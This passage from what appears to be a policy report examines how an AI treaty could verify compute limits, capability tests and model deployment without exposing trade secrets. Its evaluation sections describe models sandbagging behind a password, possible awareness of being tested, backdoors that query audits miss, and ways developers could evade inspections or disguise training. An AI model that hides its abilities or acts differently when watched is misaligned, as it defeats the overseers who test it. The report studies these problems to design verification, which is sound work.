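Re-execution is harder to apply to reinforcement learning because the training data don't exist when the run begins. In ordinary training, the developer can commit to all the data before it knows which weights the chips will record, which makes it hard to invent a false history. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend that protection to reinforcement learning, and Baker and colleagues note that the developer can't put the data in a random order beforehand either. The developer could still fingerprint each batch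 of the model's attempts before training on it. The verifier would then have to repeat some of the generation to confirm that the model had produced them, which means running the developer's reinforcement learning environments.

### Undeclared sites

Everything so far concerns chips that the verifier knows about. A developer's training records won't reveal a hidden data centre, so the verifier has to find out whether any chips are unaccounted for.

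At 35% utilisation, a hidden site with 5,000 of the chips in the example would take four and a half years to reach 5 × 10^26 operations, so a site working alone would need to be larger to matter. Ten sites of that size working together would take less than six months. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips more reliable than searching for buildings because training can be spread over several sites in this way.

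Shavit proposes a directory that records who owns each advanced AI chip, from the factory onward. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips this advanced, so other countries could plausibly monitor them all. Each chip would carry a permanent serial number, and owners would report sales and losses. Inspectors would pick serial numbers from the directory at random and ask to see the chips. The inspectors would need production, sales and shipping records, which may be commercially sensitive but contain none of the six secrets.

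Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip could reply to signals from servers around the world, and the delays would show roughly where it was without revealing what it was doing. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its replies could fake its location.

Older chips are the main gap in Shavit's scheme. When he proposed it, manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of them, many without the security features it requires, and governments may never be able to locate them all. A verifier can therefore confidently rule out only hidden training runs too large for the missing chips to perform.

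## What does a declared compute figure reveal about a developer's models and plans?

Suppose a developer declares that it used 3 × 10^26 operations to train its newest model, and the verifier confirms the figure. A rival who sees the figure can estimate the model's size and the amount of training data. If the declaration includes dates, the rival may also learn when to expect the next release.

### From compute to model size

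A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little data or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best balance by training more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. One of their methods was to fit the results to a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

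L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters N grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens D grows. The constants A, B, α and β are estimated from the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that because α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the compute budget. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

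Earlier models were far from this ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher at only one or two tokens per parameter. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. It beat Gopher on nearly every test.

A rival can use the rule in reverse. Training compute C is about 6ND, so if the developer used r tokens per parameter, then C = 6rN² and N = √(C ÷ 6r). For 3 × 10^26 operations:

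- at 20 tokens per parameter, N is about 1.6 trillion and D about 32 trillion;
- at 100 tokens per parameter, N is about 0.7 trillion and D about 71 trillion.

The rival has to consider the higher ratio because developers now often train smaller models, which cost less to run, on more data than the rule recommends. Serving a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 1.6-trillion-parameter model would use as much compute to serve 100 trillion tokens as it took to train. The smaller model would use less than half as much to serve the same number of tokens. Google trained its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, almost 900 tokens per parameter, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026).

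The estimated model size N depends on the square root of the ratio r, so a fivefold difference in the ratio changes the estimate by a factor of only 2.2. If the rival is right that the ratio lies between 20 and 100, the rival can use the compute figure to estimate the model's size to within a factor of about two.

### How far the estimate can be wrong

Some developers publish both a model's size and the number of tokens it trained on, so the method can be tested against those figures. The table shows the results for three models in Epoch AI's data, assuming 20 to 100 tokens per parameter.

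| Model | Training compute (operations) | Estimated parameters | Actual parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 250–560 billion | 405 billion |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 115–260 billion | 70 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 75–170 billion | 37 billion active, 671 billion in total |

The method works for the largest Llama model, which Meta trained on 39 tokens per parameter, but fails for the 70-billion-parameter model because Meta trained it on 214 tokens per parameter.

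DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so the formula gives at best the number of active parameters (those each token uses), and the total can be many times larger. A model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would have about 350 billion active parameters and 6.4 trillion in total. A rival who didn't know the design would therefore have to consider totals from 0.7 trillion to more than 6 trillion.

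Post-training adds more uncertainty. Most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), but developers have since expanded post-training quickly. If half of the declared total went to post-training, a rival who treated the whole total as pretraining would overestimate N by a factor of 1.4. If nine-tenths did, the factor would be 3.2.

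Synthetic data can have a similar effect. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data. If the total combines 2 × 10^26 operations for the larger model with 10^26 for the smaller one, the estimate of the smaller model's size will be 1.7 times too high. The agreement has to decide whether to count that compute anyway, since a developer could otherwise move compute out of the declared total by training the larger model first.

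The best ratio may also depend on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) cites evidence that models need fewer tokens per parameter when the data are better. Hoffmann and colleagues also warned that their rule might overestimate the best model size at large budgets, and 3 × 10^26 operations is about 500 times what Chinchilla used.

### Combining the figure with a model's answers

A rival would like to know a model's size because it largely determines the computing and memory needed to serve the model, and so the developer's costs. Once the model is on sale, rivals can estimate its size in other ways. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on roughly 1,300 factual questions, many of them very obscure, on the theory that a model needs parameters to store facts. After calibration on 93 open-weight models, the test could estimate a closed model's total parameters to within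 about a factor of three.

Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters. The test can be badly wrong when a model declines to answer. It put Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the older Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion, a gap Li attributes to the newer model's more frequent refusals.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) derived minimum sizes for 21 closed models from how well they continued famous texts. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of open-weight models with an average error of about 53%, using only the kind of limited access that companies sell.

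A declared compute figure adds less to what a rival knows about a released model's size than it first appears to. But a rival that can estimate the number of active parameters (N) can combine it with the declared compute (C) to calculate the number of training tokens, D = C ÷ 6N. If the rival knows N to within a factor of three, it knows D to within a factor of three as well. It knows the ratio of tokens to parameters, which is part of the training recipe, only to within a factor of nine, because the error in N counts twice.

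None of this works before release, when outsiders can't query the model, so a declaration may be the only evidence a rival has about it.

### Compute schedules as roadmaps

The dates in a declaration are probably more useful to a rival than the compute total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, most likely from May to September 2024. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, so a rival who had seen a declaration when the run began would have had about nine months' notice.

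Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that competition encourages developers to keep training runs short, so a rival who knew a run's start date could make a reasonable guess at its end date. Developers also carry out smaller "derisking runs" to prepare for a final run, and a group of these in the records could reveal a large run before it starts.

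A list of runs can also expose failures. Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, stops at 5 × 10^25, and starts another of the same planned size two weeks later. A rival would suspect that something had gone wrong and that the next model would be late. The list can also hint that a completed run disappointed. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If rivals had known that OpenAI finished a very large run in September 2024, and had then seen no GPT-5 that autumn, they might have guessed months before GPT-4.5 was released that the run had fallen short.

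The size of a training run can also indicate what a company is working on. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, spending $2 million on the newer kind of post-training could make a model with $20 million of pretraining perform as well as one with $200 million. If OpenAI had declared a low compute total for GPT-5 before its release, the figure would have suggested this strategy to rivals. Declaring pretraining and reinforcement learning compute separately would have revealed it directly, so the breakdown is more sensitive than the total.

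Rivals can also compare a run's declared compute with the company's stock of chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, when OpenAI had around 500,000 chips, a run of 10^27 operations would have occupied about half of them for three months. A competitor who knew of such a run could infer that OpenAI had only about half its chips left for customers and experiments during that time.

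Outsiders can reconstruct some of this history after release. Li compared models' wrong answers to obscure questions, since models that share weights tend to make the same mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56% of the questions that both got wrong. Between each version and the next from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the overlap was below 10%, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time. Each comparison used only 7 to 71 questions, and the method can't detect a training run that never led to a product.

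### What outsiders already know

Outside estimates of compute are fairly good for whole companies but poor for individual training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI made the estimate easier by disclosing that its computing used 1.9 gigawatts of power. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't reveal how it divides its chips between DeepMind and other uses.

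Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three grades of confidence for compute estimates of individual models, with 90% ranges that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4's estimate has the widest range because it depends on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. A 31-fold error in compute becomes a 5.6-fold error in model size.

When there is too little information about the hardware or the model, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. But even models from one company differ widely in how efficiently they turn compute into a score. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 186-fold difference on a mathematics test, much larger than on their broad test. Most developers of closed models haven't published their actual compute figures, so it is hard to know how far off Epoch AI's estimates are.

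Data centres are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff count cooling units in satellite images to estimate a site's power, then use that figure to estimate the number of chips. They expect a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. In the two cases where they later learned the real cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right. However, they adjusted the method using some of the same data they tested it on.

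One estimate put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The analysts had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Groups also disagree about the same sites. *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

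Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, and its staff often can't tell which company is using a site. A rival can therefore learn roughly how much computing a competitor has, but not how the competitor is using it. A declaration of individual runs would reveal that use.

### Ways to report less

A machine can check a developer's exact compute figure without people seeing it. The developer could commit to the figure with a fingerprint and let a guarded cluster confirm that a less precise public statement is true.

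A developer could report a band, much as chemical plants declare production in ranges. A tenfold band widens the size estimate by a further factor of √10, or about three. If the developer declares only that it used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, a rival who assumes 20 to 100 tokens per parameter would estimate 0.4 to 2.9 trillion parameters instead of 0.7 to 1.6 trillion. How much information the verifier loses depends on where the bands begin and end. A limit of 5 × 10^26 would fall inside this band, and the declaration wouldn't show whether the developer had complied, so the agreement should put a boundary at the limit. The developer should also report only after a run ends. Otherwise rivals could infer how fast the run was going from the day it moved into a higher band.

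A yes-or-no answer about a threshold reveals even less, though the verifier can't tell from a "no" whether a developer is close to the threshold or far below it. The question also has to cover all the compute behind a model, including any earlier runs it continues from. Rivals can sometimes guess the answer without being told. To find models that might have used more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI looked for any that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to have passed that threshold.

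A fixed compute threshold becomes less informative as more models pass it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed the EU AI Act's threshold, which dates from 2023. When nearly every serious developer has passed a threshold, rivals and verifiers learn little from confirming that one of them has.

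Delaying the declaration until a model's release best protects the developer's schedule. If OpenAI had declared GPT-4.5's training dates on the day it released the model, rivals would have learned little they could still use. Some models are never released, so the rule would also need a final deadline, perhaps a year after the training run ends. But a verifier who waits that long can't stop a forbidden run, and the developer could have been using the model internally for months.

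The agreement could reduce this drawback by delaying only what people see. The developer would send a fingerprint at the same hour every day, whether or not it was training anything, and the checking equipment would raise an alarm as soon as a run crossed the limit.

Company-wide compute totals reveal the least, because outsiders can already estimate them. They are also the least useful for checking a limit on individual runs. At 35% utilisation, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have performed 5 × 10^26 operations in about five days, so its annual total would be far above the limit even if every run complied. But if a small developer's total is below the limit, that total is enough to show that every run complied.

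The table compares the options for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. The sizes assume 20 to 100 tokens per parameter and a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

| What the developer reports | What a rival can infer about size | Main cost to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 0.7–1.6 trillion parameters | None |
| Band from 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.4–2.9 trillion | Can't check a limit inside the band |
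| "No" to a threshold of 5 × 10^26 | At most about 2 trillion | Can't see how close the developer is |
| Exact figure after release | 0.7–1.6 trillion, but later | Learns of a violation too late to stop it |
| Company total | Almost nothing about one model | Can't check individual runs at a large company |

A developer could combine several of these. The verifier would get an immediate yes-or-no answer about the total compute behind each model, and the public would see a tenfold range for that total some months after release. The exact figure and the dates would stay inside the checking equipment unless a check failed.

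## What must be observed to check a claim about what a model can do?

A compute figure gives only a rough idea of a model's abilities. To check a claim such as "this model scores below Y on a weapons test", a machine has to run the model's weights on the test and mark the answers, but no person needs to see the weights. The test seldom needs the data mixture or the training code. Claims about how a developer trained the model are harder to check without those two secrets.

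### How an evaluation runs

Suppose an agreement requires a model to score below 20% on a test of how much it could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators write 500 questions, and experts agree on the right answers. Software puts each question to the model, usually several times because the answers vary, and marks the replies. With 500 questions, a model whose true score is 20% could easily score anywhere from 16% to 24%, so the agreement must specify how large a margin the developer needs.

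Most of the work goes into elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. Evaluators reword the questions, give the model tools such as a search engine, or write software that lets it work through a task in many steps. This takes time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators had about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. In three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

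### What each kind of access exposes

With query access, also known as black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the answers while the developer's servers run the weights. They could use the answers to estimate the model's size, as rivals do with released models. They could also train another model on the answers, but a test produces little text. If the model answers 500 questions ten times each, at 2,000 tokens an answer, it produces 10 million tokens. Epoch AI estimated that distilling DeepSeek's R1 took 400 times as many.

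A model that refuses to answer a weapons question may still be able to answer it. Evaluators therefore ask the developer to provide a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, and to switch off the separate programs that block dangerous requests. Querying this version exposes no more of the six secrets than querying the ordinary one. The danger is that a malicious evaluator could use it to get help with a cyberattack.

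Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it helps evaluators tell whether a model that failed a task was unable to do it or held back. The reasoning is also useful to rivals, because it is good training material and might reveal something about the developer's reinforcement learning.

Evaluators may also want the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. If a model picks a dangerous option once in 10,000 tries, asking it 1,000 times will miss this about 90% of the time, whereas the probabilities show it directly. These probabilities can also expose part of the architecture, as Charnock and colleagues warn. Suppose a model's last layer is 8,192 numbers wide and its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The model calculates its 100,000 scores from those 8,192 numbers, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 8,192 patterns. Someone who collects slightly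 more than 8,192 complete lists can count the patterns and so learn the layer's width. The developer can make this much harder by returning only the few probabilities the test needs.

In fine-tuning, evaluators supply examples, the developer's machines train the model on them, and the evaluators test the result. This can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. It uses the weights, some hyperparameters and part of the training code. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that good hyperparameters can take weeks or months to find, so using the developer's own is more efficient. The evaluators don't need to see them, because they can upload their examples through an interface like the ones companies already sell to customers.

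The most revealing requests are for activations, the intermediate numbers a network produces as it works, and gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. Evaluators use them to look for knowledge that the model doesn't express and to construct inputs that make it misbehave. A thief could use activations to calculate weights. Suppose a layer multiplies 10,000 incoming numbers by a 10,000 × 10,000 grid of weights to produce 10,000 outgoing ones. Anyone who records both sets of numbers for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can solve for the whole grid.

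Those records contain 200 million numbers, twice as many as the grid. Stealing an entire model this way would require moving more data out of the building than the weight file contains, so a limit on outgoing data still protects the weights. The limit doesn't protect the architecture, because the number of activations in a layer is the layer's width.

Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run almost any program on the model without letting them copy its weights. They could write the programs using a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. The developer would need a way to object to particular requests, and somebody would have to settle disputes.

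| What evaluators ask for | Secrets a machine uses | What a person could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Weights | Rough size of the model |
| A version without safeguards | Weights | The same, plus dangerous information |
| Visible reasoning | Weights | Possible hints about reinforcement learning |
| Next-token probabilities | Weights | Part of the architecture |
| Fine-tuning | Weights, hyperparameters, part of the training code | Little about the recipe, if done through an interface |
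| Activations and gradients | Weights | Architecture, and the weights if enough data can leave |
| Details of the training data | None, if the developer just describes them | Up to the whole data mixture |

Evaluators don't need the last item to mark a test, but it can help them design one. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the developer lists the topics it excluded from the training data. At the middle level, it says what share of the data could have dangerous uses. At the highest, it gives the dataset's full composition and cleaning methods. The highest level would show a person the data mixture, one of the secrets a rival with plenty of chips would most want. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, can probably manage the risk. That seems reasonable for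 auditors who need the company's future business, but much less so for inspectors from a rival state.

### What government testers receive

The US government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part. The announcement mentions information-sharing but not access to weights, training data or code.

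OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI all voluntarily let the US government test their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Helpful-only models therefore shouldn't be a major obstacle in principle, since competing companies already give them to a government.

The UK's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make developers submit models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). In September 2026 Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the institute (Jones 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute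 until US officials had tested them. One official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

The US government reversed the decision in October. Britain's AI minister then said he was very confident of being able to test the latest models, but wouldn't promise that the arrangement would last (Stan 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Britain is a close American ally, and the official's reason was unrelated to trade secrets. A rival country's inspectors could expect worse treatment, so a treaty would have to give evaluators a right of access that neither the developer nor its government could suspend.

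### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access can't support a rigorous audit. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they mostly find the problems they think to look for. They could easily miss a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when a particular trigger appears. A developer that knows the questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

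*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. Queries work on any type of model, are easy to repeat and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also holds that the results are sure to match how the system would behave in practice, but they may not if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

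Evidence for this problem has grown since. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. A model might also sandbag, or hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a contest between two teams, with researchers from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

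One team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, which meant doing badly on certain tests unless a password appeared in the question. A second team spent 160 person-hours trying to find those two by reading answers, rewording questions and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the other three models.

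The second team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Some honest models also improved, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

Detecting sandbagging matters less for a treaty than this result suggests, because an inspector checking that a model scores below Y needs to know what it can do, and can use the score after fine-tuning. The agreement would have to apply Y to that score from the start. Otherwise, an honest developer could violate it because its model had learned something from the example. The fine-tuning also worked only when the example came from the test on which the model was underperforming. For a weapons test, evaluators would have to put a correct answer to a dangerous question into the checking equipment, so they would want to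 encrypt it.

The contest had only one team of detectives, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a password may be easier to overcome than sandbagging that a model works out for itself. But their set-up closely matches the case of a developer deliberately training a model to fail an inspection. Scher and Thiergart warn that, for sufficiently advanced systems, it may be impossible to prove that elicitation was adequate. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

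Queries can therefore prove that a model breaks a limit, because a model that answers enough weapons questions correctly has the ability, but they are much weaker evidence that a model stays below one. Fine-tuning makes that evidence considerably stronger while revealing little more secret information. The case for examining activations is less clear. In the contest, programs that read activations detected deception in one sandbagger but also raised false alarms over harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. Charnock and colleagues cite other studies in which access to a model's internals revealed behaviour that queries had missed, so an agreement might reserve such access for models whose abilities have jumped sharply.

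### Testing the right model

A developer could submit a weak model for testing and use a stronger one. Scher and Thiergart propose that trusted equipment compare fingerprints of the weights and the code that runs them across training, testing and deployment. The fingerprints identify the model without disclosing it. A machine can connect the tested model to a declared training run by repeating part of the run and checking that the final weights have the same fingerprint as the tested model's.

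Developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so the fingerprints of the tested and released versions won't match. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of changes, so the developer could show that the two versions differ only slightly. But a small change to the weights can greatly change what a model can do. Taylor and colleagues, for instance, restored a hidden ability with only one example.

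Running the whole test again on the final version would be safer. For a model with 1 trillion parameters, generating 10 million tokens of answers takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the compute in the earlier training example. Repeating the fine-tuning and the human parts of the evaluation would take more resources, but software could perform most of the steps.

Helpful-only versions complicate the comparison because their weights differ from those the public will use. The verifier would need fingerprints of both versions, and a machine would have to repeat the training that separates them. Evaluators could instead fine-tune the release version to stop refusing. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training.

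If the equipment for matching fingerprints isn't ready, evaluators can repeat their tests on the version customers use and compare the scores. That wouldn't reveal a stronger model that the developer keeps to itself. Scher and Thiergart think intelligence agencies might notice the economic or military effects of a powerful secret model, but would find it harder to detect one the developer used for AI research or cyber operations.

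### Claims that reach into training

Some safety rules concern what a developer did during training, such as removing dangerous material from the data. Even an honest developer could wrongly claim to have done this. Casper and colleagues report that auditors of widely used public datasets have found abusive content that earlier checks missed.

Suppose the data contain 50 trillion tokens in 50 billion documents. If a machine checked 3 million documents at random and found nothing dangerous, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million was dangerous. But the data could still contain up to 50,000 dangerous documents, which could be enough to teach a model a great deal.

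The machine would therefore have to check every document. A small classifier with 100 million parameters would need about 10^22 operations to read all 50 trillion tokens, or 0.003% of the operations in a training run of 3 × 10^26. At 35% utilisation, a guarded cluster of 1,000 chips like those in the earlier example could do this in about four hours. If the classifier wrongly flagged one document in 10,000, it would raise 5 million false alarms, and a more capable model would have to sort them so that people didn't have to read the data.

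The search is useful only if the developer trained the model on the dataset that the machine searched. To check this, a machine would have to repeat samples of the training, which involves the architecture, hyperparameters and training code as well as the data. Rule drafters should consider whether they need this claim. One purpose of removing dangerous data is to make an ability hard to recover, and a weapons test that includes fine-tuning measures more directly how hard that is.

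A developer might also claim that it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators can test whether the model refuses using only its weights. They try to bypass its safeguards with any separate filters switched off, so that any refusals come from the model itself. But if the rule requires a particular kind of safety training, a machine has to examine the post-training data and the code that used them. Confirming that the training took place also shows little about how well it works, since anyone with the weights can probably reverse it.

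A third type of claim is that the test questions weren't in the training data. The verifier could encrypt its questions and have a machine search the dataset for them, so that neither side saw the other's material, but a search for exact matches would miss reworded questions. It would be simpler to write new questions after the developer has committed to the weights, because then the verifier wouldn't need to examine the data.

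A developer can use leaked test questions to raise or lower a model's score, depending on what it wants to show. A developer that wants a high score would teach the model the right answers, while one that has to stay below a limit would teach it to get those questions wrong. A search of the training data might find the questions in either case, but testing with new questions deals with both problems.

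Scher and Thiergart suggest that interviews and whistleblowers could help verify loosely worded safety commitments. Neither requires new technology, but an engineer who explains how a filter works may also describe the data mixture to the interviewer.

### What the results give away

Test results are sensitive even if every file stays secret. The AI Security Institute compared test scores and found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed models in cyberattack skill since 2025, when they were mostly six to ten months behind. Someone who obtained an unreleased model's scores could use a similar comparison to estimate how far ahead its developer was. Scores from a series of checkpoints would also show how quickly the model was improving, and a sudden gain in one skill would suggest what the developer had been working on.

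A government can also use a high score on a cyberattack test to judge what a rival state may soon be able to do. Even from a "fail" on a weapons test, the other side learns that the developer has a model with a dangerous ability. Sharing transcripts is riskier still, because they may contain instructions for causing harm or reveal ways around the safeguards.

The checking equipment could report only whether the score was below Y. But evaluators normally read some transcripts to make sure a low score isn't caused by a broken tool or a badly worded question. They could debug the test on an open-weight model and let only a machine read the secret model's answers, though they might then miss a fault that appears only with the secret model.

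## What must be observed to check a claim about how models are deployed?

A capability test shows what a model can do, but not whether the developer's servers are running that model. An agreement might require a developer to make four separate claims about its servers:

- they run only approved models;
- the required safeguards are running;
- total use stays under a limit;
- chips declared for serving aren't training anything.

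Inspectors can sometimes check the limit on use and the ban on training by looking only at hardware. Confirming which models are running requires a machine to repeat some of the developer's computations.

### The least each claim requires

To check that a developer serves only approved models, a machine has to connect real answers to an approved set of weights. A fingerprint of a file on disk isn't enough, because the chips could be running a different file. The inspector needs to see only a list of approved fingerprints and a verdict.

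Safeguards usually include a system prompt (instructions the developer places before each conversation) and classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers). Inspectors can test a public product without access to any secrets by sending it forbidden requests from ordinary accounts, but this shows only that the safeguards work for those accounts. To check that they work for everyone, a machine has to rerun the classifier on a sample of recorded requests and confirm that the developer answered none that the classifier should have blocked.

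A chip count may be enough to check a limit on total use. Ten thousand of the chips in the earlier training example could perform at most 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so they couldn't break a daily limit of 2 × 10^24. A limit in tokens would be harder to check, because each token takes about two operations per active parameter. The same chips could process at most 8.6 trillion tokens a day on a model with 100 billion active parameters, but 86 trillion on one with 10 billion. The verifier would therefore need to know the number of active parameters, which is part of the architecture, so the agreement should set the limit in operations.

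If the chips could exceed the limit, something has to measure their activity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside the chips that would count clock cycles or track a similar indicator. The checking equipment could add up the readings and report only whether the total was under the limit.

Inspectors can rule out large training runs on serving chips by checking that the cables between small groups of chips are too slow for such runs. Scher and Thiergart also consider measuring the chips' power draw during approved inference and looking for later departures from it. But an inspector would have to review the code during the first measurement, and would therefore see the serving software. A cheat might also be able to disguise training as inference by accepting a slowdown of, say, 20%.

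*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become unreliable as models do more computing while they answer and as fine-tuning becomes more powerful. A limit on all operations, whatever their purpose, would avoid this problem.

### Recording the traffic and repeating a sample

The leading method for checking what servers run is to record their traffic and later repeat a random part of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a detailed version:

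1. Record. Taps on the cables copy everything that enters or leaves a group of machines, including users' requests and the model's answers.
2. Commit. The taps send the verifier fingerprints of the traffic. The developer calculates the same fingerprints from its own copy, to make sure that the taps send nothing else. It keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch contains.
3. Sample. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random.
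4. Re-execute. The developer gives a vetted cluster inside the data centre the matching traffic, the weights and the details of how it ran the model. The cluster confirms the fingerprints and runs the model again.
5. Compare. The cluster checks the new result against the recorded answer and the model against the approved list, then releases a verdict.

A developer that can't produce the traffic behind a fingerprint fails the check immediately. If the traffic is genuine but the answer doesn't match, the developer may have lied about the model or there may have been a technical fault. The two sides need an agreed way to find out which.

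The position of the taps determines what they can miss. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts them on every link between a data centre and the outside world. There they could catch the results of hidden work on the way out, but wouldn't directly prevent the work. The *System overview* draft suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips. If a developer secretly trained a model within one of these groups, it would have to send a very large file of weights past a tap to use the model elsewhere. If the developer served the model from the same group, the answers wouldn't match those of an approved model.

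The draft's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system. Engineers still need to find out what traffic crosses these boundaries and how much of it a machine could reproduce.

Rerunning the sample should take very little computing. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* calculates that rerunning 3,200 exchanges gives a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of all its exchanges. At 6,000 tokens per exchange, this takes about a hundred-thousandth of the computing needed to serve 2 trillion tokens, which is roughly a day's traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

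For a company that serves a trillion tokens a day, however, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or about 170,000 exchanges. Smaller violations take longer to find. With 3,200 checks a day, the verifier has a 27% chance of detecting a 0.01% violation on the first day and a 96% chance within ten days. The verifier would need more than two and a half years to have a 95% chance of detecting a hidden service that handles only a million tokens a day. The method suits a rule about serving models at scale much better than a complete ban on using a particular model.

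### Why honest reruns don't match

Rounding makes re-execution difficult because the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the answer to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the calculation behind one person's answer. This seldom matters, but when two next tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be completely different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000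 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it always picked the token with the highest score.

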